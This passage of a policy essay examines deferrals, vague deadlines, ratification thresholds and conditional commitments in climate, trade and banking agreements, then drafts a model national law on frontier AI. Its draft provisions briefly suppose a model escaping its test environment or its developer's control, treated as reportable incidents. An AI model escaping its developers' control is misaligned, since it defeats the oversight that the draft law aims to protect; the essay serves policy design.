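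The clause covers only incident reports, so a federal reporting law would not replace SB 53's other duties, such as the transparency reports listed in *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. It also covers only federal standards, so a developer could not use it to follow New York's rules, or to follow a G20 agreement unless the federal government adopted the agreement's terms.

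Officials would still have to judge whether a federal rule is equivalent to California's. California usually requires a report within 15 days, but the deadline is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A federal law requiring a report within 72 hours in every case would be stricter than California's rule for most incidents and looser for the most urgent ones. The office could refuse to designate the federal law, or it might decide that the two were substantially equivalent overall. Because the office "may" designate a standard but does not have to, a company cannot count on relief from double reporting.

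Under an equivalence clause, companies may have to adapt twice, which a deferral with an end date avoids. This is a small problem for an incident report but a much larger one for rules such as those on ships' engines or bank capital, where a short deferral with a firm default may be better.

### What experiments suggest about vague dates

Some deferrals have a vague end date, such as "early next decade" or "once the technology matures". Laboratory experiments on climate cooperation offer indirect evidence on how people respond to such limits. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each to give to the group. Each chip given paid €0.05 to every member. But if the group gave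 fewer chips than a threshold representing a climate tipping point, each member lost €15.

Some groups knew the threshold was exactly 150 chips, or 15 each. For the others, a computerised wheel picked the threshold from a range after everyone had contributed. Before contributing, the students told one another how much they intended to give, but they were not bound by these pledges.

When a group's total lies within the range, an additional expensive chip costs the giver €0.95 after the €0.05 return and lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1 divided by the width of the range. That reduction is worth €1.50 to the giver if the range is 10 chips wide, but only €0.75 if it is 20 wide. The chip is worth giving if the range is narrower than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

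| Possible threshold | Value of one more chip in avoiding the loss | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | None for certain; one group cut its risk by 7% | 18% |

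Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, although the range widened by only five chips at each end. In an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

The same reasoning applies to a deadline. Suppose a company gains 2 units from each month it stalls, and will lose 12 if the default arrives before it has agreed to a common rule. If the default could arrive at any time in a 24-month window, one more month of stalling adds a 1 in 24 chance of losing 12, an average loss of 0.5, so the company stalls. If the window is three months, the average loss from another month is 4, so the company does better to settle. On this reasoning, drafters can leave some doubt about how severe a default will be, but should fix its date.

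But the students were uncertain about the amount, not the date. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, tested uncertainty about the deadline itself, with more mixed results. Players gave more in the early rounds and matched one another more, but they shared the burden less equally, and great uncertainty seemed to make success less likely. So a vague deadline can prompt some early effort from people who fear running out of time.

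A vague limit also seems to be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold. But making the limit slightly clearer may not help. In the experiment described in *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change*, a warning that narrowed the threshold to between $84 and $156 did not significantly increase cooperation, while one that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 did. A minister who replaces "in due course" with "within the next few years" may therefore achieve very little.

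### How end dates fail

In the laboratory the loss followed automatically, but legislators can move their own deadlines. If each two-year deferral has a chance r of being renewed when the talks have not succeeded, the average wait in the 20 per cent example becomes 1.8 ÷ (1 − 0.64r) years. A 50 per cent chance of renewal lengthens the wait from 1.8 years to 2.6, and a 90 per cent chance to 4.2. If renewal is certain, the wait is five years, the same as with no end date.

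Serial renewal is easy to spot after the second or third time, as with the EU's exemption for long-haul flights. Earlier signs include a decision to renew that comes after the old date has passed, or reasons that repeat the previous ones with a new year attached. Requiring a fresh vote helps only if the people voting are willing to say no. Another remedy is to apply part of the default at each renewal, so that delay has a consequence. In the trawler example, fuel payments could fall by a quarter each time the minister extended the deferral.

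A default can also be too mild to matter, in which case the people who would have to obey it don't bother to lobby against it. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general change, by regulation, which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced that power with an annual report that recommends changes for them to consider, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The report may be useful, but the law stays the same if legislators ignore it.

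Some defaults are too harsh to be believable. In 2011 the US Congress gave a committee of its members until that November to agree on at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years. If they failed, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013, half in defence and half in other programmes, so that both parties would want to avoid them. The committee still failed, and Congress delayed the cuts by two months, let them start in March 2013 and later eased them several times. A critic can spot this problem before the deadline by checking whether anyone is preparing for the default. If the ministry has drafted no guidance and companies have budgeted for no change, they expect an extension. A smaller penalty that the government would actually impose puts more pressure on the talks.

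Finally, a deadline is of little use if nobody has agreed on how to tell whether the condition has been met. The American fact sheet on the fishing agreement describes Article 12 as requiring "more comprehensive" rules, whereas the treaty requires "comprehensive" ones. A modest addition to the 2022 agreement might be enough to save it under the American wording, but a government could argue that it was not enough under the treaty's. Members have until 2029 to agree on what "comprehensive" means, and those who want the agreement to survive will be tempted to define it loosely. The EU's 70 per cent test for the global aviation scheme avoids this problem.

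The timing of a review also matters. The WTO's fisheries committee does not have to complete its first full review of the 2022 agreement until September 2030, a year after the agreement may have ended.

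## Acting first, and promising more if others follow

An end date limits how long a government waits. A government can also do part of the job at once and make a conditional commitment, stating in writing how much more it will do if others join.

### The EU's offer of 30 per cent

In March 2007 EU leaders made a "firm independent commitment" to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. The European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2007) also offered a cut of 30 per cent, provided that other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and that the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately". Stavros Dimas, the EU's environment commissioner, said the EU wanted to convince the United States and others by setting an example, Agence Europe reported.

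At the Copenhagen talks in 2009, countries that produced about 80 per cent of world emissions made pledges. The following May, the European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) concluded that the conditions for raising the EU's target to 30 per cent were "clearly not met". Other governments could hardly have known what would meet them, because EU leaders had not put a number on "comparable", listed the countries that counted, or appointed anyone outside the EU to decide.

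By then the offer had become much cheaper to honour. In 2008 the Commission expected the 20 per cent target to cost at least €70 billion in 2020. After the recession it lowered that estimate to €48 billion and put the cost of a 30 per cent cut at €81 billion. The larger cut would therefore have cost the EU €11 billion more than it had first expected to pay for the smaller one, although its companies now had less money to invest.

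EU emissions were already 23 per cent below their 1990 level in 2014, according to the European Commission's *Climate change* (2015). The European Environment Agency later put the cut at 26 per cent in 2019 and 34 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic lowered emissions. The EU passed the 30 per cent cut it had offered conditionally, although nobody had met the condition. The unconditional 20 per cent target did more to cut emissions than the conditional offer, because EU countries had to plan for it whatever happened in Copenhagen.

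Perhaps a better-drafted offer would have failed too. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012) estimated that an emissions cut by any major emitter lowers the cost of cutting for all the others, but apparently not by enough to change their policies. The EU also had a mixed record of carrying out conditional promises. In the 2010 document, the Commission repeated that the EU would act on shipping emissions if there was no international agreement by the end of 2011. No agreement was reached, but the EU began charging for those emissions only in 2024.

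### Who can block a threshold

Most treaties are conditional commitments too, because they bind a country only once enough others have ratified. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. *Russian decision on ratification* (2004), a UNFCCC press release, gives the American share of those emissions as 36 per cent and the Russian share as 17 per cent.

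Keeping the total below 55 per cent took countries with more than 45 per cent, so no country could block the treaty alone when governments adopted it. After Bush rejected it, only 64 per cent remained, and any country with more than 9 per cent could block it. In general, if a treaty needs a share T and countries with a share S have already refused, another country can block it if its own share is above:

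100 − T − S

In May 2004 the EU agreed to support Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin said this "cannot but affect positively our position on the Kyoto Protocol", as DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* (2004) reported. He also said the two issues were not linked, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*, but few governments would admit to trading a ratification for a concession. Russia had little to lose from the treaty, which only required it to keep emissions at their 1990 level, because its emissions had fallen steeply with the Soviet economy. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* gives 16 February 2005 as the date the protocol took effect, more than seven years after its adoption.

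The Paris Agreement also needed 55 countries and 55 per cent of emissions to take effect, but it counted the whole world's emissions. The UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* lists China at 20.09 per cent, the United States at 17.89, the EU at 12.08 and Russia at 7.53. No two countries had the 45 per cent needed to block the agreement, and China, the United States and Russia together had just enough. Governments adopted the agreement in December 2015, and it took effect on 4 November 2016, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*.

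Paris was also easier to accept because each country chose its own target, so the threshold explains only part of how quickly the agreement took effect. The threshold applied only to its entry into force, which is why the agreement still binds 194 parties after the United States has left it twice. Anyone drafting a threshold should work out which countries could still block the agreement if the one most likely to refuse does so. The digital tax treaty fails this test because the United States holds enough points to block it alone.

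### Promises that take effect together

A conditional promise can also free governments that are waiting for one another in a circle. Suppose three countries make these promises:

| Country | Will cut (million tonnes) | If the others together cut at least | What the others promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 15 | 16 |

If each country waits to see the others' cuts first, nobody starts. If the promises take effect on the same day, all three conditions hold and the countries cut 21 million tonnes. A promise to cut "if the others also commit" can therefore succeed where a promise to cut "after the others have acted" cannot.

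The arrangement can collapse if one country asks for too much. If B demanded cuts of 20 from the others, B would drop out. A would then have only C's 5 to count on, so A would drop out too, and then C would.

Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, propose something similar for the Paris Agreement. They argue that countries free ride because most national pledges are unconditional. Their proposal is modelled on a compact among American states that have promised their electoral college votes to the winner of the national popular vote. The promise takes effect once the states in the compact hold 270 of the 538 votes, so a state can join early without risk.

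The promises have to be binding, because in a prisoner's dilemma each country gains by breaking its word once the others have acted. If countries are free to do that, their promises are "cheap talk", as *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* points out.

### One number for everyone

*Price Carbon—I Will If You Will* (MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, 2015) uses a game to explain how a common commitment changes incentives. Ten players have $10 each and can put money into a pot, which a referee doubles and shares equally among them. A player gets back only 20 cents for each dollar they put in, so a selfish player gives nothing.

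Now the referee makes everyone pay the lowest amount that any player pledges. If the lowest pledge is $4, each player pays $4 and gets $8 back. A player who pledges $10 can never lose, because nobody pays more than the lowest pledge. A player with the lowest pledge gains by raising it. All ten therefore pledge $10 and each end up with $20.

MacKay and colleagues compare a common commitment to a speed limit. If drivers each chose their own limit, enforcing it would achieve nothing. People accept a common limit lower than the one they would choose for themselves because it slows other drivers too. MacKay and colleagues propose a common minimum carbon price. Each country could introduce it as a tax or a trading scheme and would keep the revenue. At Kyoto, negotiators suggested at least ten formulas for dividing up emissions cuts but agreed on none, and settled on individual targets that ranged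 from an 8 per cent cut to a 10 per cent increase.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested the idea on 500 people in Munich. They put the players in groups of four and gave them different amounts of money and different returns from a common project. Each unit invested returned between 0.4 and 0.8 units to the player who invested it and 2.2 to the group as a whole. Players chose whether to join a negotiation, had three minutes to exchange proposals, and then decided how much to invest.

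Each group negotiated in one of three ways. Under individual commitments, players promised only their own investment. Under a tailored package, they proposed an amount for each participant, and a package was binding only if all participants accepted it. Under a uniform minimum, each proposed one minimum for all participants, and the lowest proposal applied. The table shows average investment as a share of what would have been best for the group.

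| What players negotiated | Players differ, promises enforced | Players differ, promises not enforced | Players identical, promises enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| Tailored package | 48% | 34% | 58% |
| Uniform minimum | 83% | 52% | 57% |

Even without enforcement, the uniform minimum did better than individual commitments with enforcement. The tailored package failed mostly because players could not agree on one. Only 43 per cent of those negotiations produced a deal, although the deals reached were ambitious. When all four players were identical, an equal split was the obvious deal, and the uniform minimum lost its advantage over the package. Countries differ, so the columns where players differ are closer to real talks.

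In the groups whose members differed, between 82 and 89 per cent of players joined the negotiations, and the uniform minimum did not drive people away. But four students are easier to bring together than 192 countries. As with a treaty that every state must ratify, the more participants there are, the more likely one is to propose zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels accept that some countries will always be unwilling and suggest starting with a few large ones. MacKay and colleagues would instead set the price by a supermajority vote.

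Developers could use a uniform minimum to set how long they wait before a new AI model helps to build the next one. Each company would propose a wait, and all would adopt the shortest. If three companies proposed 90, 60 and 30 days, all three would wait 30 days, so none would wait longer than its most reluctant rival. A government would probably have to run the process, because antitrust law limits what competitors can agree among themselves.

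Experiments on leaders are less encouraging. In *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (2018), one player led and three followed. The leader's conditional promise raised contributions only if it was credible or made a large difference to the followers, and only if the leader did not gain disproportionately. So if a company that is ahead in AI offers to slow down on terms that preserve its lead, it may persuade nobody. In *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, early unconditional cuts by large emitters were important for dividing the effort efficiently, but small emitters demanded to keep more of their emissions as the large ones conceded more.

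Public opinion is another obstacle. Aklin and colleagues found that only unconditional pledges raise support abroad, and only slightly. They also found that people in most countries were willing to make part of their own country's pledge conditional, but only the part above roughly what the world needs from an average country to prevent dangerous warming. Voters may therefore see a largely conditional pledge as a sign that a government is not serious, even if its negotiators understand the reason for the conditions.

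### Drafting a conditional commitment

The EU's offer could have followed four rules, which the table applies with illustrative numbers.

| Rule | What the EU offered in 2007 | What it could have offered |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can check the condition | "Comparable" cuts by some countries and "adequate" contributions by others | A country counts once its law sets a carbon price of at least €15 a tonne |
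| Few can block it | Other developed countries and the more advanced developing ones all had to act | Any countries count, and none of them is essential |
| Steps are small and matched | One jump of 10 points | One extra point for every 5 per cent of world emissions that the qualifying countries produce, up to 10 points |
| A floor depends on nobody | A 20 per cent cut | A 20 per cent cut, which the EU raises if it becomes much cheaper |

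Based on the emissions shares used for the Paris threshold, action by China would have raised the EU's target by 4 points even if the United States had refused to act. Action by both countries would have raised it by 7 points.

A simple condition, such as requiring other countries to adopt a carbon price, would leave out a country that closes its coal plants by decree, and a government could meet it on paper while exempting its largest polluters. A drafter can add a second way to qualify, such as a measured fall in emissions, but each addition makes the condition harder to check. It also matters who checks. Under Appendix A of its safety policy, for example, Anthropic itself judges whether its rivals have met the condition.

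Small steps help because they limit what a country can gain by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma with a cost of 3 and a benefit of 2, a country that stays out after the other has acted gains 1 unit more than if it had kept its word. Suppose the two countries divide the measure into ten equal steps, and each stops if the other does. A country that cheats on the first step gains 0.1 but loses the other nine steps, which are worth 0.9. Cheating is worthwhile only near the end, so negotiators do better if they leave the number of steps open.

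A government can set the floor wherever acting alone is worth the cost. That level may be higher than it seems. The economist Ian Parry argues in *Reflections on the International Coordination of Carbon Pricing* that many countries would gain from a substantial carbon price even before counting any benefit to the climate, mostly because burning less coal reduces deaths from air pollution.

### Three first moves that led to agreements

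Hoel's model shows that moving first can backfire when talks follow, but several international agreements began with one or two governments acting early. These cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they don't show how often the approach works, but they can help explain why others followed.

**Ozone.** The United States banned CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before countries agreed on a treaty limiting CFCs. By the mid-1980s it was threatening to go much further. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to protect the ozone layer, and a settlement required the agency to decide on new rules by late 1987. Senators introduced bills that would have restricted imports from countries without similar controls. American producers, who now expected limits at home, dropped their opposition to international limits in 1986.

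The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1998. It also banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, unless those countries could show they were keeping to its limits. A country that stayed out to attract CFC factories would therefore lose most of its customers, and would lose more as more countries joined. Developing countries got ten more years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for it. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

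The US environmental agency estimated that the treaty would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided over many decades, at a cost of $21 billion. Sunstein reports that making the same cuts alone would still have brought about $1.4 trillion. These estimates depend on how one values lives far in the future, but the gap between benefits and costs is so wide that the United States was plainly in the game of harmony.

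Frontier AI resembles CFCs in having few producers and a large American market. An AI treaty could also copy the CFC treaty's trade rule by restricting sales of advanced chips to countries that haven't joined, since customs officers can count chips. But companies have not agreed on a unit for AI capability, whereas governments could measure CFCs in tonnes. CFC producers also expected to sell the substitutes, while a company that stops building a dangerous model has no obvious replacement to sell.

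After several Latin American countries failed to pay their debts in the early 1980s, American regulators made banks hold more capital. The banks complained that foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones, could lend with much less. Congress told the regulators in 1983 to seek similar rules abroad, but the talks in the Basel Committee went slowly. In January 1987 the American regulators and the Bank of England published their own common standard.

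Japan came to terms with the United States and Britain within the year, and in July 1988 the Basel Committee's members agreed on minimum capital of 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. New York and London were the main centres of international banking, and foreign banks feared that they would have to meet the Anglo-American standard there without having had a say in it. Joining the talks gave them some influence. Japan won its banks the right to count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shares as capital, so their capital shrank when the Tokyo stock market fell in 1990.

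The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that the accord mainly served to shift costs from American banks to Japanese ones. If they are right, the accord is still evidence that first movers can get others to follow, but through market power rather than by setting a good example.

Two governments were enough in 1987 because no large international bank could do without both of their markets. For AI, the comparable markets are the United States and the EU, and Britain would need at least one of them as a partner. Bank regulators could also check capital against audited accounts. Nobody audits AI companies' safety work in that way yet, though outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI and might become a substitute.

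**Arctic fishing.** In 2008 the US Congress called for international talks on fishing in the Arctic. In 2009, without waiting for the talks, the United States closed about half a million square kilometres of its own Arctic waters to commercial fishing until scientists knew more about the stocks. No fishing industry there stood to lose from the closure.

In 2015 the five countries with Arctic coasts, including Russia, declared that they would keep their own fishing boats out of the high seas around the North Pole. China, Japan, South Korea, Iceland and the EU, whose fleets might later have gone there, then joined the negotiations. All ten signed an agreement in October 2018 that bans commercial fishing in 2.8 million square kilometres and sets up a joint research programme. The ban lasts 16 years and then renews for five years at a time unless a member objects.

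All ten parties had to ratify the agreement, so any of them could have blocked it. It took effect in June 2021, which suggests that a bad ratification threshold does little harm when no party wants to block the agreement. Governments also remembered the central Bering Sea, where foreign fleets had fished the pollock stock to collapse by the early 1990s.

This case suggests limiting an activity before anyone earns a living from it. Governments are too late to do that with today's chatbots. They might manage it with AI that does AI research entirely by itself, but companies are already spending heavily to build it, so the opportunity is closing faster than it did in the Arctic. It would also be harder to check compliance, because a satellite can spot a fishing boat in a closed area but can't show what the computers in a data centre are doing.

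### Charging countries that stay out

A group of first movers can also make staying out expensive. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club, whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 world regions, almost no regions stayed in a club without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough to bring in most regions. At $50 it took about 5 per cent, and at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff left many regions outside.

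A simplified calculation shows why high prices are much harder to sustain. Suppose a country emits 500 million tonnes, and each $25 added to the carbon price leads its companies to cut emissions by another 10 per cent. The cheapest cuts cost almost nothing and the most expensive cost the full carbon price, so the average cost is half the carbon price. Suppose also that the country exports $100 billion of goods to the club and bears half of any tariff.

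| Carbon price | Emissions cut (million tonnes) | Cost of joining | Tariff at which joining is as cheap as staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 50 | $0.6 billion | 1.25% |
| $50 | 100 | $2.5 billion | 5% |
| $100 | 200 | $10 billion | 20% |

Doubling the carbon price doubles both the emissions cut and its average cost per ton, so the cost of joining quadruples and the tariff has to quadruple too. The calculation leaves out the country's own benefits from lower emissions, which would make joining more attractive.

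Unlike the EU's border charge, Nordhaus's tariff would fall on all imports, clean or dirty, from countries outside the club. It would be easier to administer and harder to avoid, but Nordhaus acknowledged that it would break existing trade rules. He also left retaliation out of his model. Trump's tariff threats over Canada's digital tax show that large countries can also use trade penalties to stop others from acting. The Climate Club that Germany and other governments launched in 2023 has no tariff.

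In *The Club Approach*, Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2017) simulated which clubs would survive and grow. They found that a few large members could be enough to start a club, especially if they included the United States and the EU, but that disputes between members over other matters could hold it back.

Trade law allows more measures against outsiders than ministers sometimes suggest. In 1989 the US Congress banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles as well as the United States did. American trawlers had to fit their nets with a grid that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization.

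In October 1998 the organisation's Appellate Body accepted that a country may restrict imports to conserve turtles, but ruled against the way the United States had done it. American officials had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not seriously tried to negotiate one with the four countries that complained. They had also given some countries three years to adapt and others four months, and had in effect required the same equipment everywhere.

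The United States kept the ban but applied it differently. It accepted other methods that protected turtles about as well, gave exporting countries a fairer hearing and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could restrict imports. In October 2001 the Appellate Body ruled that the United States had to make serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate but did not have to conclude a treaty, because that requirement would give every country in the talks a veto.

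Under these rulings, a minister cannot claim that trade law requires a government to wait until talks succeed. A country that wanted to apply a safety rule to foreign AI models could offer talks to all the countries affected, give their companies equal time to adapt, accept different safeguards that work equally well and let companies contest a refusal. But the shrimp cases concerned goods, and online access to an AI model is usually a service. The agreement on services allows measures that are necessary to protect life and health, but it lacks the exception for conserving natural resources, under which the American ban was upheld. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, so a government that objected to an AI rule might well retaliate instead of suing.

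## A worked example: drafting an AI law while the talks go on

Suppose a middle-sized country buys most of its AI from abroad, hosts few frontier developers, and hopes that a summit in November 2027 will agree on a common rule. Its government could pass a law now with the measures that work without other countries' cooperation, and have that law give way to the common rule if countries agree on one. The ten gaps that Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed are a good place to start, because Britain is in a similar position.

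### Sorting the ten gaps

Whether a country can deal with a harm alone often depends on where the harm occurs. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* gives two examples. If a model can easily be drawn into sexual conversations with a child, a country can keep it off the market even if the United States takes a different view. But if someone abroad uses a model the country has banned to make a virus, the virus will cross the border anyway.

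| Gap | Who else must act | Why | Doubt about the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of acceptable harm | Nobody | Each country decides which risks its people should bear | Small: an unusual definition makes foreign tests harder to use |
| Incident reporting | Nobody | The government learns of the danger whatever others do | Small: the duty misses companies that sell nothing there |
| Whistleblower protection | Nobody | Local courts can protect local workers | Some: most of the people who know about dangers work abroad |
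| Liability and redress | Nobody | Victims can sue where the harm occurred | Some: the company may own little there |
| Legal access to models | Nobody | The government can make access a condition of sale | Serious: companies may leave |
| Power to halt deployment | Nobody | A regulator can stop sales at home | Serious: companies may leave, and people keep models they have downloaded |
| Independent verification | A few others | Few countries have enough auditors, and companies will resist a separate audit in each | Some: the country could simply accept foreign audits |
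| Safety evidence before release | A few others | Companies can reuse one file in several markets | Serious: they already write similar documents for the EU and California |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | Nearly all frontier states | The work happens abroad | Small: the country can cover the few developers it hosts |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Nearly all frontier states | One publisher anywhere is enough to defeat them | Some: the country can cover publishers at home |

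Whistleblower protection is more useful than the small number of local AI jobs suggests. In October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told British MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A country can give people like these a safe way to raise warnings, although it can't stop a Californian company from firing them.

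Government access to models for testing is harder to classify. Ritchie argues that voluntary testing may fail when countries most need it. A company may prefer not to be told about a new danger, because if a government institute warns it and it releases the model anyway, victims could use the warning in a negligence claim. That is a good reason for a legal power to require access, but a company can escape the power by not selling in the country.

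The British government already asked for something close to this in October 2026, when it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and impose sanctions. A developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim of learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with the details left to later regulations. If Smith is right, the government sought power over some foreign developers seven weeks before Jonathan Reynolds said that no single country could pass a law to regulate frontier AI.

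A few partners would be enough for verification. The Tony Blair Institute's *Exploring EU-UK Collaboration on AI* argues that Britain's skill in testing models and its large auditing and insurance industries suit it to checking AI systems, and that closer work with the EU would benefit both. Partners for sharing incident reports are also easy to name, since the British government plans to limit such sharing under its bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

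### Four provisions

The duties that need no other country, and that give companies little reason to leave, start as soon as the law does:

> From 1 July 2027, a large developer that offers a frontier model here must report any serious incident, wherever it happens, to the regulator within 72 hours. A model's escape from its test environment is a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. No employer may punish a worker for warning the regulator of a danger in good faith. The developer must give the regulator access to any model on sale here within 14 days of a written request.

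The words "wherever it happens" matter because most incidents will happen abroad, as the Hugging Face hack did. The deadline is the same as New York's, so a company can send one report to both. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also promised to look at how companies and operators could report near misses. The access duty applies only to models already on sale, so it can't delay a launch.

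Testing before release could drive companies away, and it works better if several countries share the work. It therefore starts later, on a date that falls after the summit:

> From 1 May 2028, the regulator may require safety evidence and an independent test before a developer releases a frontier model here, and may delay the release by up to 60 days. It must accept an equivalent foreign test. It must suspend any of these powers while a common rule at least as strong binds the developer, and restore the power if that rule lapses. The minister may postpone the start date once, to 1 November 2028 at the latest, and only if governments have signed a binding text that will take effect by then. The regulator may bring the powers into force early, for six months, on 14 days' notice, if a model escapes its developer's control or a test shows that it has crossed a danger limit.

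A declaration signed in November 2027 would not stop these powers, because it would not be binding. The regulator would compare each power separately with the international rules, so a strong international rule on testing could replace the national one without also removing the power to delay a release.

The danger limits belong in regulations that officials can update. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended leaving thresholds, model access and reporting formats to expert bodies. It also recommended that the first law cover only well-resourced developers, and it warned the government not to rush. That advice is more than two years old, but the case for keeping thresholds easy to update is now stronger. Two OpenAI tools have already beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, so a law that used that test as its limit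 would have been out of date before it took effect.

The institute should not be the regulator, because companies are more willing to show their models to a body that cannot punish them. Ritchie and the Tony Blair Institute both make this argument. Ritchie would also strictly limit what the institute and the regulator may tell each other, as financial authorities do. The Tony Blair Institute would let the testers share relevant information with regulators for defined purposes. The draft could bar the two bodies from sharing information except where the testers see an imminent danger to life.

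Limits on training need nearly every frontier state, so they wait for named countries:

> When the United States and China both have laws in force that limit the training or publication of models above a stated capability and let outside inspectors check compliance, the regulator must apply the same limit here within 90 days. It must lift the limit if either country repeals its law.

This trigger gives both countries a veto. A drafter would normally avoid that, but here either country could defeat the limit anyway by carrying on. Since the country drafting the law trains few frontier models, the provision's main effect would be to stop developers from moving there to escape a common limit. If the two never agree, nothing is lost, because the rest of the law doesn't depend on this provision.

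Finally, someone has to explain the waiting:

> On 1 April and 1 October each year, the minister must publish what the talks have achieved since the last report, how likely a binding agreement is within a year, what harm has occurred in the meantime, and, for each unused power, which event the minister is waiting for. A minister who is more than 30 days late loses the right to postpone.

| Date | What happens |
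|---|---|
| January 2027 | The government introduces the bill |
| 1 July 2027 | Incident reports, whistleblower protection and access to models on sale begin |
| 1 October 2027 | First report, a month before the summit |
| November 2027 | Summit |
| 1 April 2028 | Second report, which says whether the minister will postpone |
| 1 May 2028 | Testing before release begins |
| 1 November 2028 | Last possible start if the minister has postponed |
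| No fixed date | Training limits, 90 days after the United States and China both qualify |

Six months from introduction to law is fast for a technical bill. If Parliament took a year, the first duties would start in January 2028, but the testing date could stay the same.

### If companies withhold their products

Companies sometimes hold models back. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It found that 11 per cent came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all, as did 7 per cent in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law and especially its rules on training models with personal data. Meta was the most cautious, delaying or withholding about a quarter of its releases in the EU.

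The most capable models mostly reached Britain and the EU without delay. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a common index of capability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, though developers there could use the model at once. Delays became rarer over the years, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

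GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays. But the Act's duties for developers of these models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. Euronews quotes John Lidiard, who worked on the study, as saying that policymakers should consider the risk of delay. The EU seems to be doing so, since its parliament has been considering changes that would make data rules easier for AI developers to work with.

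In the earlier example, the institute tests seven of ten new models under voluntary agreements. If a legal duty led companies to withhold 7 per cent of their models, the regulator could still test 9.3 out of ten. But the companies in the study had never faced a general duty to hand over models before release, and companies might withhold a much larger share under one.

Under the draft, a company that dislikes testing before release has until May 2028 to argue for a lighter version, and no test can delay a launch by more than 60 days. The draft would fail if several leading companies left together. The regulator would then have no models to test and businesses would lose their tools, which is Reynolds's worry. According to Constantin, Reynolds said that having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. The government could respond by shortening the delay.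 It should not write an automatic retreat into the law, because companies would then know exactly how to trigger it.

A country can also lose access to a model without regulating anything. In 2026 American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model, which was already widely available, and Mythos, which it had offered only to selected organisations. GovAI thinks American security concerns may now be a greater obstacle to European access than European regulation. Smith concludes that Britain should avoid friction because it depends on American and Chinese models, while Ritchie thinks the Fable episode shows why a government needs its own powers. Neither approach would have kept Fable available, because Washington made the decision.

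### If a trading partner threatens tariffs

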